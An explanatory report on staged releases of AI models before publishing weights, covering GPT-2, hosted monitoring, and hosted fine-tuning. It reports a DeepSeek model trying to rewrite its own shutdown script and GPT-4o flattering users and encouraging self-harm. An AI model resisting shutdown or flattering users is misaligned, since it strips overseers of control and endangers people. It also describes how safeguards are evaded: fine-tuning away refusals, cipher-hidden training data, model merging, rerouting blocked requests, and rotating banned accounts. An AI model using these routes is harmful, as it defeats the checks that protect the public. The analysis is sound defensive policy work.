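# Technical safeguards in the staged release of an AI model before its weights are made public

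## What a staged release is and which safeguards survive publication

In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access to an artificial intelligence model, then gradually extends access to more, with the option to stop or change course at each step. For some developers, the final step is to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download and run the model. Publication cannot be undone, and several of the safeguards that worked before it no longer apply.

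### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, which are set during training, and code that combines those numbers with whatever the user types. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and change the model.

Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends requests through a website, or through a programming interface (API) that other software can use, and receives the model's output. The provider can read each request, withhold an answer and close the user's account. With an open-weight model, the weights are public. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models. It also cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail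 the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than the original training, and people mostly use it for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a general model to legal or medical work. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the product of a 2024 workshop, points out that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe depending on who does it and how. A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can monitor what customers do with it, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model in private.

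Downloading a large model is easier than running it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. That price deters some people, but it gives the developer no control. Anyone with the money can rent similar hardware from a cloud company, and some small models trained to imitate larger ones run on a personal computer.

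A developer's lack of control over published weights matters most when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page, which makes the model harder to find, and post a corrected version, but neither step affects the copies people already have or the products they have built on them.

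### GPT-2 and the first meaning of the term

The best-known early staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, which was new, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or individual weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released them one at a time. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. The 355-million version came out in May, along with a collection of text generated by all four, so that other researchers could build detectors for the larger models before those models were available to download. The 774-million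 version followed in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI reasoned that larger models tend to write better text, so experience with a small version could inform the decision about the next. Meanwhile, it monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It sorted possible abusers by skill, from curious amateurs, to people able to build a spam tool, to state-sponsored groups with long-term plans. It found some discussion of misuse on the forums, but this had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of the technology. It found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code.

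Four outside institutions also studied the model, either with a copy provided under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain showed people fake news stories written by GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, so the final release looked like a smaller step than the one before it. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and reported that it learned to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but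 fine-tuning weakened detection. In one test of a simpler method, accuracy dropped to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews.

OpenAI felt confident publishing the full model because it had seen minimal evidence of misuse and many good applications. It acknowledged that state-level groups are hard to observe, and it expected staged release to affect mainly actors with low or moderate skill. By then, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had independently replicated GPT-2. One of them decided against publishing, but another group released a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI wrote that once the smaller versions and a description of the method were public, motivated people could rebuild the rest whether or not it released anything more.

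Each stage of the GPT-2 release irreversibly published a model's weights, so OpenAI could withhold only the next size up. The releases provided useful evidence because people used each model without a provider in between, just as they would use the next one. But a downloaded model sends no data back to its developer, so OpenAI had to rely on forums, which mainly show people careless enough to plan in public. The lack of visible misuse in 2019 is therefore good evidence about amateurs but very little evidence about anyone else.

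### The same model, more people

The meaning of "staged release" began to shift with the next model, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API when it launched in 2020. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) gave two of its reasons: the API brought in money, and it let the company respond to misuse and broaden access over time, which it could not do with a published model. Each stage now gave more users access to the same model.

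This second sense is the usual one today. Partnership on AI describes a staged release as one that starts behind an API, where the developer can watch for new risks, and proceeds to public weights later. The hosted stage lasts only as long as the developer can keep the weights secure. Stability AI tried roughly this sequence in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

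"Staged release" is now also used for rollouts in which the developer widens access to a hosted product. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the request of the US administration. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Such a rollout resembles the early steps towards public weights, and a developer can learn similar things from it, but a mistake is less serious because the company can still withdraw the model.

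In either sense of staged release, the developer has to predict something it has not observed. If it publishes a small version first, it sees unsupervised use but has to guess what a more capable model would add. If it hosts the full model first, it sees the capability it intends to publish but has to guess what people would do without its supervision. It is hard to say in general which guess is safer, since the first fails if capability jumps between sizes and the second fails if supervision was what prevented problems. Recent proposals for open-weight models mostly favor hosting the full model first, and much of the technical work on staged release is meant to reduce the resulting uncertainty about unsupervised use.

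### The steps between closed and open

Solaiman set out six levels of access in 2023: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The scheme helped move the debate beyond "open versus closed" and made the main trade-off clear, since each step towards openness makes outside audits easier and risks harder to control. Solaiman lists "staged" as a separate level, although it is a path through the others, and reserves "fully open" for systems whose developers publish everything, including training data and code. For safeguards, the decisive point comes earlier, when anyone can download the weights without approval, so this report uses "fully open" to mean that.

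In 2025 Solaiman and colleagues shifted the emphasis from what a developer makes available to what people can actually use. Few people can run a public model that needs a rack of expensive chips, while a closed model with a good chat window may reach far more, including malicious users with no technical skill. The risk of a release therefore depends not only on its stage but also on how many people use the model, what they can do to it, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

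More recent proposals give more detail on the options between closed and fully public release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is a 2026 policy statement by Thinking Machines, the AI company that makes the open-weight Inkling models. It describes offering limited API access, monitored general access, hosted fine-tuning, and access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers before making the weights public. Casper and colleagues add intermediate technical measures that split a model between the user's machine and the provider's, tie it to approved hardware, or encrypt it.

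| Step | What the user can do | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Send requests to the hosted model, by invitation | Weights, filters, logs and the choice of users |
| Monitored general access | Send requests with an ordinary account | Weights, filters, logs and the power to close accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data, on the provider's servers | Weights, sight of the training data and the power to revoke access |
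| Vetted access to internals | Inspect the model's inner workings, and sometimes alter them | The choice of users, and more if the work stays on the provider's machines |
| Partial or locked deployment | Run part of the model, or run it only under set conditions | The missing part, the hardware check or the key |
| Public weights | Run, alter and share the model without approval | Nothing technical, for copies already downloaded |

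A developer may skip steps or run several at once for different groups. If a researcher gets access to internals by receiving a copy of the weights, they can pass that copy on. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that each additional partner raises the chance of a premature release through a hack or a leak. Partial and locked deployments are not open-weight releases in the usual sense, even if a developer calls them that, because the user cannot run the whole model independently.

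Sources also disagree about what should move a model from one step to the next. In the 2023 scheme, a staged release runs over a predetermined period, and Solaiman and colleagues still argued in 2025 that a set time frame for releasing the weights can build trust in the process. Thinking Machines reject an automatic sequence and want each step to depend on what the developer has learned. A fixed schedule gives outsiders something to hold the developer to, but reaching a date doesn't show that a model is safe to publish. On that point the evidence-based view seems right, provided that the developer states its release conditions (the evidence it must have before it widens access) in advance. Thinking Machines acknowledge that they have not yet worked out what that evidence should be.

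### What travels with the weights

A model's safeguards fall into two groups. Service-side safeguards run around the model on the provider's servers, so they don't protect copies that other people run once the weights are public. Weight-level safeguards are trained into the weights and come with every copy, so their value after publication depends on how hard they are to remove.

An output filter is a separate, service-side program that reads what the model produces and blocks dangerous material before it reaches the user. Developers can usefully publish the filter with the weights, since a company building a product on the model may well want it. But a user who does not want the filter can leave it off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. One recent test suggests how much such a layer can matter. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety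 organisation Concordia AI found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's guardrails on, and in 40% with them off. This is one behaviour in one evaluation, but anyone who had tested only the protected service would have reported less than a third of the rate that a user of the bare weights would see.

An account ban depends even more completely on the developer's service, because without the service there is no account to ban. Bans can be very useful. Working with Microsoft, OpenAI detected and cut off several state-linked hacking groups that were using its hosted models. It argued in 2024 that this would have been impossible with public weights, because the hackers would have run the model on their own machines without any contact with the company. Approval before download is a weak substitute, because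 the developer cannot tell whether an approved user sends the file to somebody else. Licence terms are similarly weak, because a developer can hardly enforce them against use it cannot see.

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and that training changes the weights, so a downloaded copy declines just as the hosted model did until someone removes the behavior with further training. Thinking Machines did this to its own Inkling models before publication, producing variants that comply with harmful requests, and says that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights. The practice is common outside laboratories too. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose. Refusals will still stop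 a casual user who downloads the original and asks it something dangerous, but they offer little protection against anyone willing to look for an altered copy.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to a safeguard that lasts. If the developer removes detailed virology protocols, for example, the weights contain no suppressed answer for an attacker to recover. The attacker has to know what to look for, find it and give it to the model. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which such filtering markedly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and others in which it failed, including an attempt on gpt-oss. They also note that even where filtering works, a model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering therefore slows misuse of an open-weight model with a search tool more than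 it prevents it.

The term "weight-level" means only that a safeguard survives the moment of publication. A model's habit of refusing requests and a gap in its knowledge both meet that definition, but they differ greatly in how well they survive afterward.

Some developers have started to build this distinction into their procedures. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy under which it approves hosted service and public weights separately, so clearance for the first does not cover the second. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company does this because the guardrails on its servers do not accompany the weights. DeepSeek therefore leaves out the guardrails when it tests any model it plans to publish.

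### Limiting harm and gathering evidence

A safeguard in a hosted stage can limit the harm people do during that stage and give the developer information about the next one. A filter mainly limits harm, while a log of users' requests mainly provides information. A ban does some of both, since it stops one user and leaves a record of what that user was trying to do.

Safeguards that prevent harm during a staged release can also hide how the model would behave without them. Suppose a developer hosts a model for six months behind strict filters and records no serious incident. The model may be harmless, or the filters may have worked. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to continue the hosted service, because the filters will still be there next month. It is nearly all that matters when deciding whether to publish the weights, and six months of hosting cannot show which explanation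 is right unless the developer also looked at what the filters stopped or tested the model without them.

In a footnote on hosted fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues argue that a provider using the service as a step towards public weights will typically not want to restrict the data customers upload, whereas a provider that intends to keep its model closed has good reason to screen it. The first provider wants to see realistic misuse, and they argue that unrestricted users have little reason to disguise what they are doing. This last claim seems too hopeful, because a person who expects a ban or a report to the police has a reason to hide bad intentions even if the provider blocks nothing. An unrestricted stage is also more dangerous while it lasts, so the provider has to limit the harm in some other way. The most obvious way is to keep the number of users small, but that leaves fewer of the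 people whose behaviour the provider wanted to observe.

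## Monitored hosted access and what it can predict about open use

Thinking Machines wants the developer to use the stage of monitored general access to assess the misuse that may appear under open use, once the controls are removed. Casper and colleagues more modestly expect the developer to notice uses it had not foreseen and adjust its safeguards and plans. Monitoring is fairly good at revealing unexpected uses but much weaker at predicting misuse after open release, because little misuse may be seen during hosted access for several reasons, and working filters are only one of them.

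### How a provider finds misuse

Monitoring starts with deciding who gets an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of the company's hosted Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, explains that users may have to verify their identity if they seem to be reselling access or connecting from a country Anthropic does not serve. They lose access if they fail the check. People get around such controls with false identities, stolen payment cards and networks that disguise their location. Stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's software to the provider, are even harder to deal with. One hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The hacktivist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' real owners, so an identity check would have led to a legitimate customer.

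Rate limits cap how much one account can send in a given time. They slow bulk abuse and force the abuser to open more accounts, which gives the provider more to notice. A campaign to copy Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that peak, each account averaged fewer than 860 exchanges a day, a volume that an ordinary business customer's software might well reach. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

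The provider also needs a record of what people typed and what the model answered. Some customers use a service with zero data retention, which keeps no such record. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it prevents the provider from reviewing how those customers use the model. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. A developer that hosts a model mainly to learn from its use could refuse to offer zero retention during the hosted stage, though it would then learn nothing about the customers who insist on it.

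Nobody can read every log, so automatic classifiers sort them first. A classifier is a program, often a small model, that scores each request or answer for signs of a particular kind of misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. Investigators followed up even though the request had been blocked, and discovered the researchers' platform. A developer trying to learn about demand can learn more from one blocked request than from many permitted ones.

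Classifiers detect only the kinds of misuse they were built to detect. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely unimpeded, because the biological classifier is meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. Other projects consist of requests that each look harmless. A buyer who obtained equipment for Russian defence customers asked Claude for price quotes and supplier searches. A network of dating apps gave Claude instructions that read like ordinary role-play, and used it to play more than 4,700 fictional people who chatted with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks.

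Finding abuse of this kind requires looking at many sessions and accounts together. Investigators compare network addresses, payment details and reused instructions, and check them against public information online. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one French advertising agency this way. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects several ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups, partly because the users posted evidence of their activities in the groups' Telegram channel.

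Warning signs of misuse go out of date. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques, a traditional measure, is now a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. Whether someone used a chat window, an API or a coding tool was no guide either. The software people had built around the model was a better sign, because the most dangerous users had set it up to link the stages of an attack with little human input.

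A person then has to judge what the automatic systems have flagged. Suppose that one session in 200,000 involves real misuse, and that a classifier catches half of these but wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. A million sessions will produce about 1,000 false alarms and two or three real cases. Reviewers have to recognise those few, which is often difficult even with the full record. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended any harm. Misuse is confirmed only if the provider logs, flags, reviews and understands it, so the number of confirmed cases can be low because any of these steps failed.

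At the end of the process, the provider can close accounts, tighten a filter or retrain the model. A ban does not necessarily end the project behind an account. The operator of the life-science platform returned within days of losing access and was soon developing the platform further through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Monitoring by providers has uncovered varied abuse of hosted models. In a little over a year and a half to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks involved in abuse such as scams, hacking and covert political campaigns (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's count of 832 accounts includes only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The rate of abuse cannot be calculated from these reports, because the companies select notable cases and do not compare them with the total number of users or sessions.

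### The inference from hosted to open use

A developer might host a model for some months, confirm little or no misuse, and predict that public weights will also lead to little misuse. That prediction rests on roughly these assumptions: the people who will use the public weights are similar to those who used the hosted model, the developer would have detected misuse if it had occurred, its safeguards did not hide the demand for misuse, and the period was long enough for problems to appear.

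Some people avoid hosted models because they don't want a provider to read their requests, so a hosted model's users may differ from the people who would run its weights themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose reports mentioned teams experimenting with locally run copies of the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. CyberScoop reports that users of other accounts, which OpenAI thought were serving Chinese intelligence needs, asked ChatGPT how to set up the same workflows with DeepSeek.

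There is also evidence that the two groups overlap. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. Their users reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, even though they could have run a Chinese model locally. OpenAI does not know why they did this. The difficulty of running a large model may be part of the reason, but Partnership on AI notes that it is unclear how much this leads users to prefer hosted versions.

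An announced staged release gives malicious users another reason to avoid hosted access, because by waiting for the weights they lose only time and escape the risk of being banned or reported to the police. Some may be unwilling to wait. One criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, which suggests it was impatient. But a group that has no deadline and would suffer badly from exposure has a strong reason to wait.

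Nobody has documented a malicious user waiting for a model's weights instead of using the hosted version, and a provider is unlikely to, since someone who waits leaves nothing in the log. But there is good evidence that people choose models by how well guarded they are. Anthropic says that employees of Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. People who will change models for weaker safeguards would probably wait a few months for a model whose safeguards they can remove. Monitoring during the hosted stage will therefore tend to miss patient and well-resourced users, who are also the hardest to observe by other means. A published release date makes their wait easier to plan, which is a drawback of the fixed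 schedules that some advocates of staged release prefer.

Providers find a smaller share of misuse when keys are stolen, logs are missing, requests look harmless, or users divide work among several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Each provider sees only part of such an operation, and that part may look harmless.

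A developer can estimate its detection rate by having testers imitate known kinds of abuse and measuring what share of the attempts it catches. This is worth doing because the developer would otherwise have to guess the rate. The estimate will probably be too high, however, because testers can imitate only abuse that somebody has already thought of.

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of this from its own logs only because the user came back. Otherwise the logs would have shown only the refused request, just as they would if the user had dropped the idea.

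The life-science platform is a more troubling example because its operator deliberately hid the demand from Anthropic. The developers first added a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Later they routed sensitive biology requests elsewhere from the start and wrote a test that failed if any of them reached Claude. Anthropic would have seen fewer refused requests while the researchers continued as before.

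In the cases it reported, Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable or its even more capable Mythos models, apart from one attempt at copying. The company credits strong safeguards, and one case supports this. A researcher working on bird flu spent weeks using two of its weakest models because the classifiers on the better ones blocked the work. Because safeguards limited how people could use the strongest models, the near absence of reported misuse is very weak evidence of what people would do with the weights.

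A developer can partly correct for this by counting attempts as well as successes. A refused request is evidence of demand, and so is a sudden drop in refusals from a group of accounts that remains active. Both signals miss people who never try the hosted model because they expect it to refuse.

The hosted stage needs to last long enough to show how misuse develops as people build tools and copy each other. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to run cyberattacks with little human involvement. By September 2026 it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, helped by attack software that anyone can download. A six-month hosted stage that began with the first of these attacks would have ended before much of the spread was visible.

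The 832 banned accounts show a similar trend. Anthropic rated 33% of them as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year it studied and 56% in the second. Some of that rise may come from changes in what the company looked for. Even so, the first six months would have been a poor guide to the next six, even with the same provider monitoring throughout. Published weights stay in use for years, and people will combine them with tools that did not exist during the hosted stage.

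Even with these problems, the hosted stage is useful because it reveals danger much better than it rules it out. If people seriously misuse the model despite the filters and bans, the developer has strong reason to expect at least as much misuse without them. If the developer finds no serious misuse, that supports a much weaker conclusion about the safety of open release, even when every assumption behind it holds.

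### What a million clean sessions can show

Suppose a developer reviews 1,000,000 hosted sessions with a detector that catches half of all misuse cases, and confirms no misuse. Let *n* be the number of sessions, *p* the true share that involve misuse, and *d* the share of those that the detector catches. If the sessions are independent, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − *pd*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*npd*).

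The 95% upper bound is the highest rate of misuse at which monitoring would still detect no cases 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is the value of *p* at which *npd* equals 3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Here it gives 3/(1,000,000 × 0.5), or 6 cases per million sessions.

That sounds reassuring until one considers how heavily people use a popular model. Over 10 billion later sessions, 6 per million allows 60,000 cases. The true number could be zero, or anything in between, since the calculation only identifies the rates that a clean million cannot exclude. The result also depends heavily on how good the detector is:

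| Share of misuse detected | Upper bound per million sessions | Cases this allows in 10 billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 6 | 60,000 |
| 10% | 30 | 300,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000,000 |

A larger sample lowers the bound only slowly. With a detector that catches half of all cases, the developer would need six billion sessions with no detected cases to bring the bound down to ten cases in 10 billion sessions.

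The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats sessions as independent. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and one person's sessions are mostly for the same project. If the million sessions came from 20,000 people, it would be safer to count people. Assuming the same 50% detection rate applies to abusers, the upper bound is 3/(20,000 × 0.5), or 3 abusers per 10,000 users. Ten million later users could then include 3,000 abusers. Counting people is also difficult, because many people may share an account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller.

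A count of cases also doesn't measure how serious they are. The campaign against Takaichi would count as one case, although the most-viewed meme OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. Help with a dangerous virus would also count as one. If a single success could be catastrophic, neither a bound of 60,000 cases nor a bound of ten would be reassuring. The developer then has to rely on tests of what the model can do, since no realistic amount of monitoring could show that such misuse is rare enough.

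All these figures assume that later sessions resemble the reviewed ones, and publication undermines that assumption in several ways:

- **The rate of misuse can rise.** Filters and bans no longer discourage anyone, and people who avoided the hosted model or waited for the weights can now use it.
- **The model changes.** Many people will run altered versions, so the developer's million sessions involved a model that differs from the one they are using.
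- **The number of sessions becomes a guess.** Downloads leave a count on the site that hosts the file, but private use does not.
- **Detection largely stops.** Some people will use the open model through hosting companies, which Partnership on AI says should monitor their own customers. For everyone else the developer's detection rate is close to zero, so it may never find out that its forecast was wrong.

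The figure of 60,000 is therefore an upper bound only for continued hosted use under similar conditions. Deriving a bound for open use from it would require knowing how much each of these changes matters, and the hosted logs do not contain that information.

### Which improvements reach the weights

Logs are more dependable as a guide to what needs fixing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies those responsible where it can, bans the accounts and uses the findings to strengthen its safeguards. A developer that intends to publish its model also has to separate improvements to the weights from improvements to the hosted service.

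Shortly before launching its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, which changes the weights. The company had also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and it planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. Both of these measures depend on OpenAI's servers.

Most of the improvements Anthropic describes also apply only on its servers. After the copying campaigns, it strengthened the classifiers that detect them, restricted what new API accounts can alter in a conversation, and began showing summaries instead of the model's full reasoning. These changes make sense for a company that keeps its models closed, but they would achieve almost nothing for a public copy, because anyone running it can read the full reasoning directly.

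| What the developer does with its logs | Where the change takes effect | What remains after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to refuse requests like those it has seen | Weights | The refusals, until someone removes them |
| Filters the topics that abusers sought out of the next model's training data | Weights | A gap in knowledge, which users may be able to fill |
| Updates a classifier | Server | Nothing, unless users choose to run the classifier |
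| Tightens identity checks or rate limits | Server | Nothing |
| Links and bans abusive accounts | Server | Nothing for private copies |
| Turns real misuse into test cases | The developer's tests | Better tests for this model and later ones |

Test cases are probably the most valuable product of a hosted stage, because they remain useful whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Real users try things that a company's own testers do not think of, and the developer can run the same requests on the model without the service's filters to see how much the filters were preventing. These tests should also include weaknesses that are already public. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report for the research organisation FAR.AI that a publicly known bypass of an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

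However, a developer that hosts a model for six months and then retrains it to fix problems found in the logs will publish a model that the public has never used. The change may be small and the old logs still mostly relevant, but retraining can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. A sensible developer would repeat the tests on the final weights and host that version for a further period before publishing it. Each round of retraining then adds to the delay, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to fix problems on the server instead. Those fixes are quicker to make, but they do not carry over to the published weights.

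## Hosted fine-tuning and vetted access to a model's internals

A developer can learn little from logs of ordinary hosted use about the altered versions of a model that people will run after its weights are published. The developer can study some of these alterations in advance by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers, or by letting selected researchers examine and alter the model's internals.

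### How a fine-tuning service works

Thinking Machines launched its fine-tuning service, Tinker, in October 2025. The customer prepares training data and writes a short program to control the training. The program runs on an ordinary computer and sends the heavy computation to Tinker's servers through four main functions, described in Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026). The first, "sample", generates text from the model. The second, "forward_backward", runs the customer's examples through the model and calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, which measures how far the output is from what the customer wants. Then "optim_step" adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and "save_state" saves the result as a checkpoint. A training run consists mostly of repeating "forward_backward" and "optim_step".

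The customer chooses the loss function and the order of the steps, so the same service supports very different kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes several answers, the customer's program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), according to its documentation. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a grid of the model's weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights. With *r* set to 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many, so training needs far less memory.

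The addition does nothing without the original weights, so a provider could let customers download their additions while keeping the base model closed. But customers could save those files and combine them with the base model once it became public. A provider that wants to control the altered models therefore has to withhold the additions as well.

Most of the models on Tinker, such as those from Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, already have public weights, and customers can download the versions they train. For these models, Tinker is a convenience rather than a stage of release. But under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers may not download the weights of the company's own models unless it agrees in writing.

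Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that when Inkling came out in July 2026, the full weights were on Hugging Face and customers could already fine-tune the model on Tinker, so Tinker was not a separate stage of that release. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that the company did make it a separate stage in November. Customers could fine-tune the new model, which has 594 billion parameters, but could not download their checkpoints until the company published the weights. It planned to do so the following week, after outside testers had finished. Customers could complete some training runs in a week but could hardly build anything on the results, so the decision to publish probably depended much more on the outside tests than on what customers did.

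### What the provider sees and what it misses

Fine-tuning gives a customer much of the power that makes public weights risky. The customer can make lasting changes that a chat window doesn't allow, such as weakening the model's refusals or teaching it a specialised skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can override a hosted model's guardrails through a fine-tuning API. Thinking Machines accepts that the potential for misuse is higher than with ordinary API access, but argues that it is still lower than with public weights because the provider can monitor and intervene.

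The provider can read the training examples, the later requests and the model's answers. It also holds the fine-tuned model, and can test, stop serving or delete it. On Tinker, closing an account cuts the customer off from any fine-tuned version of a closed model, since the customer has no copy. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers downloaded weights, and prohibits removing safeguards to do things the policy forbids. However, the company cannot cut off access to downloaded weights by closing an account.

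A provider should put the same dangerous requests to a customer's model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers, because reading the training data is not enough to judge what the model will do. Harmless data can weaken refusals too, and customers can hide harmful data, for example by teaching the model a simple cipher with innocent examples and then supplying the harmful examples in that cipher. The best reason to include hosted fine-tuning in a staged release is that a provider that ran this comparison for thousands of customers would learn how often everyday fine-tuning weakens refusals, and by how much. Laboratory tests can't easily supply that information, because nobody knows in advance what ordinary customers will train on.

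The comparison will miss some problems. If a customer has trained the model to behave badly only after a secret phrase, standard test requests won't reveal it. In reinforcement learning, the program that scores the answers runs on the customer's machine, so the provider may see which answers scored well without knowing why. The provider also can't see what the customer later does with the answers, which could include using thousands of them to train a different model elsewhere.

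Other changes are impossible on such a service, so watching customers provides no direct evidence about them. Casper and colleagues list many ways to modify a downloaded model, several of which need direct access to its weights or internal activity:

| Change | What the user does | What a service like Tinker shows |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small addition to the weights | The actual results |
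| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the original weights | A rough guide, since LoRA often works about as well |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | Nothing |
| Pruning | Removes some of the weights | Nothing |
| Quantization | Stores the weights less precisely, to save memory | Nothing |
| Steering | Alters the model's internal activity as it runs | Nothing |

Model merging is especially hard to guard against for a provider that reviews customers one at a time. One person might train a model on legitimate chemistry, and another might train a copy to stop refusing requests for violent fiction. Neither job looks alarming, and the two models stay separate on the provider's servers. Once the weights are public, a third person can combine the two and may get a model that is better at chemistry and refuses less. The developer can test such combinations itself, but it has to guess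 which ones people will make.

Hosted fine-tuning can also make misuse look easier than it would be with public weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run whatever software they can find, from skilled developers, who can use LoRA on a single machine, and from professional teams and well-funded groups, which can do more. Few skilled developers own enough hardware to train a 594-billion-parameter model, but Tinker does the training for them. This difference may not last long after the weights are published, because other companies can then offer the same service, perhaps with less monitoring.

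Tse and colleagues observe that a capable team can remove a public model's safeguards once and share the result with people who could never have done it themselves. On a hosted service, each customer has to repeat the work while the provider monitors them. The number of customers who remove the safeguards there is therefore a very bad estimate of how many people will use an unguarded version after the weights are released.

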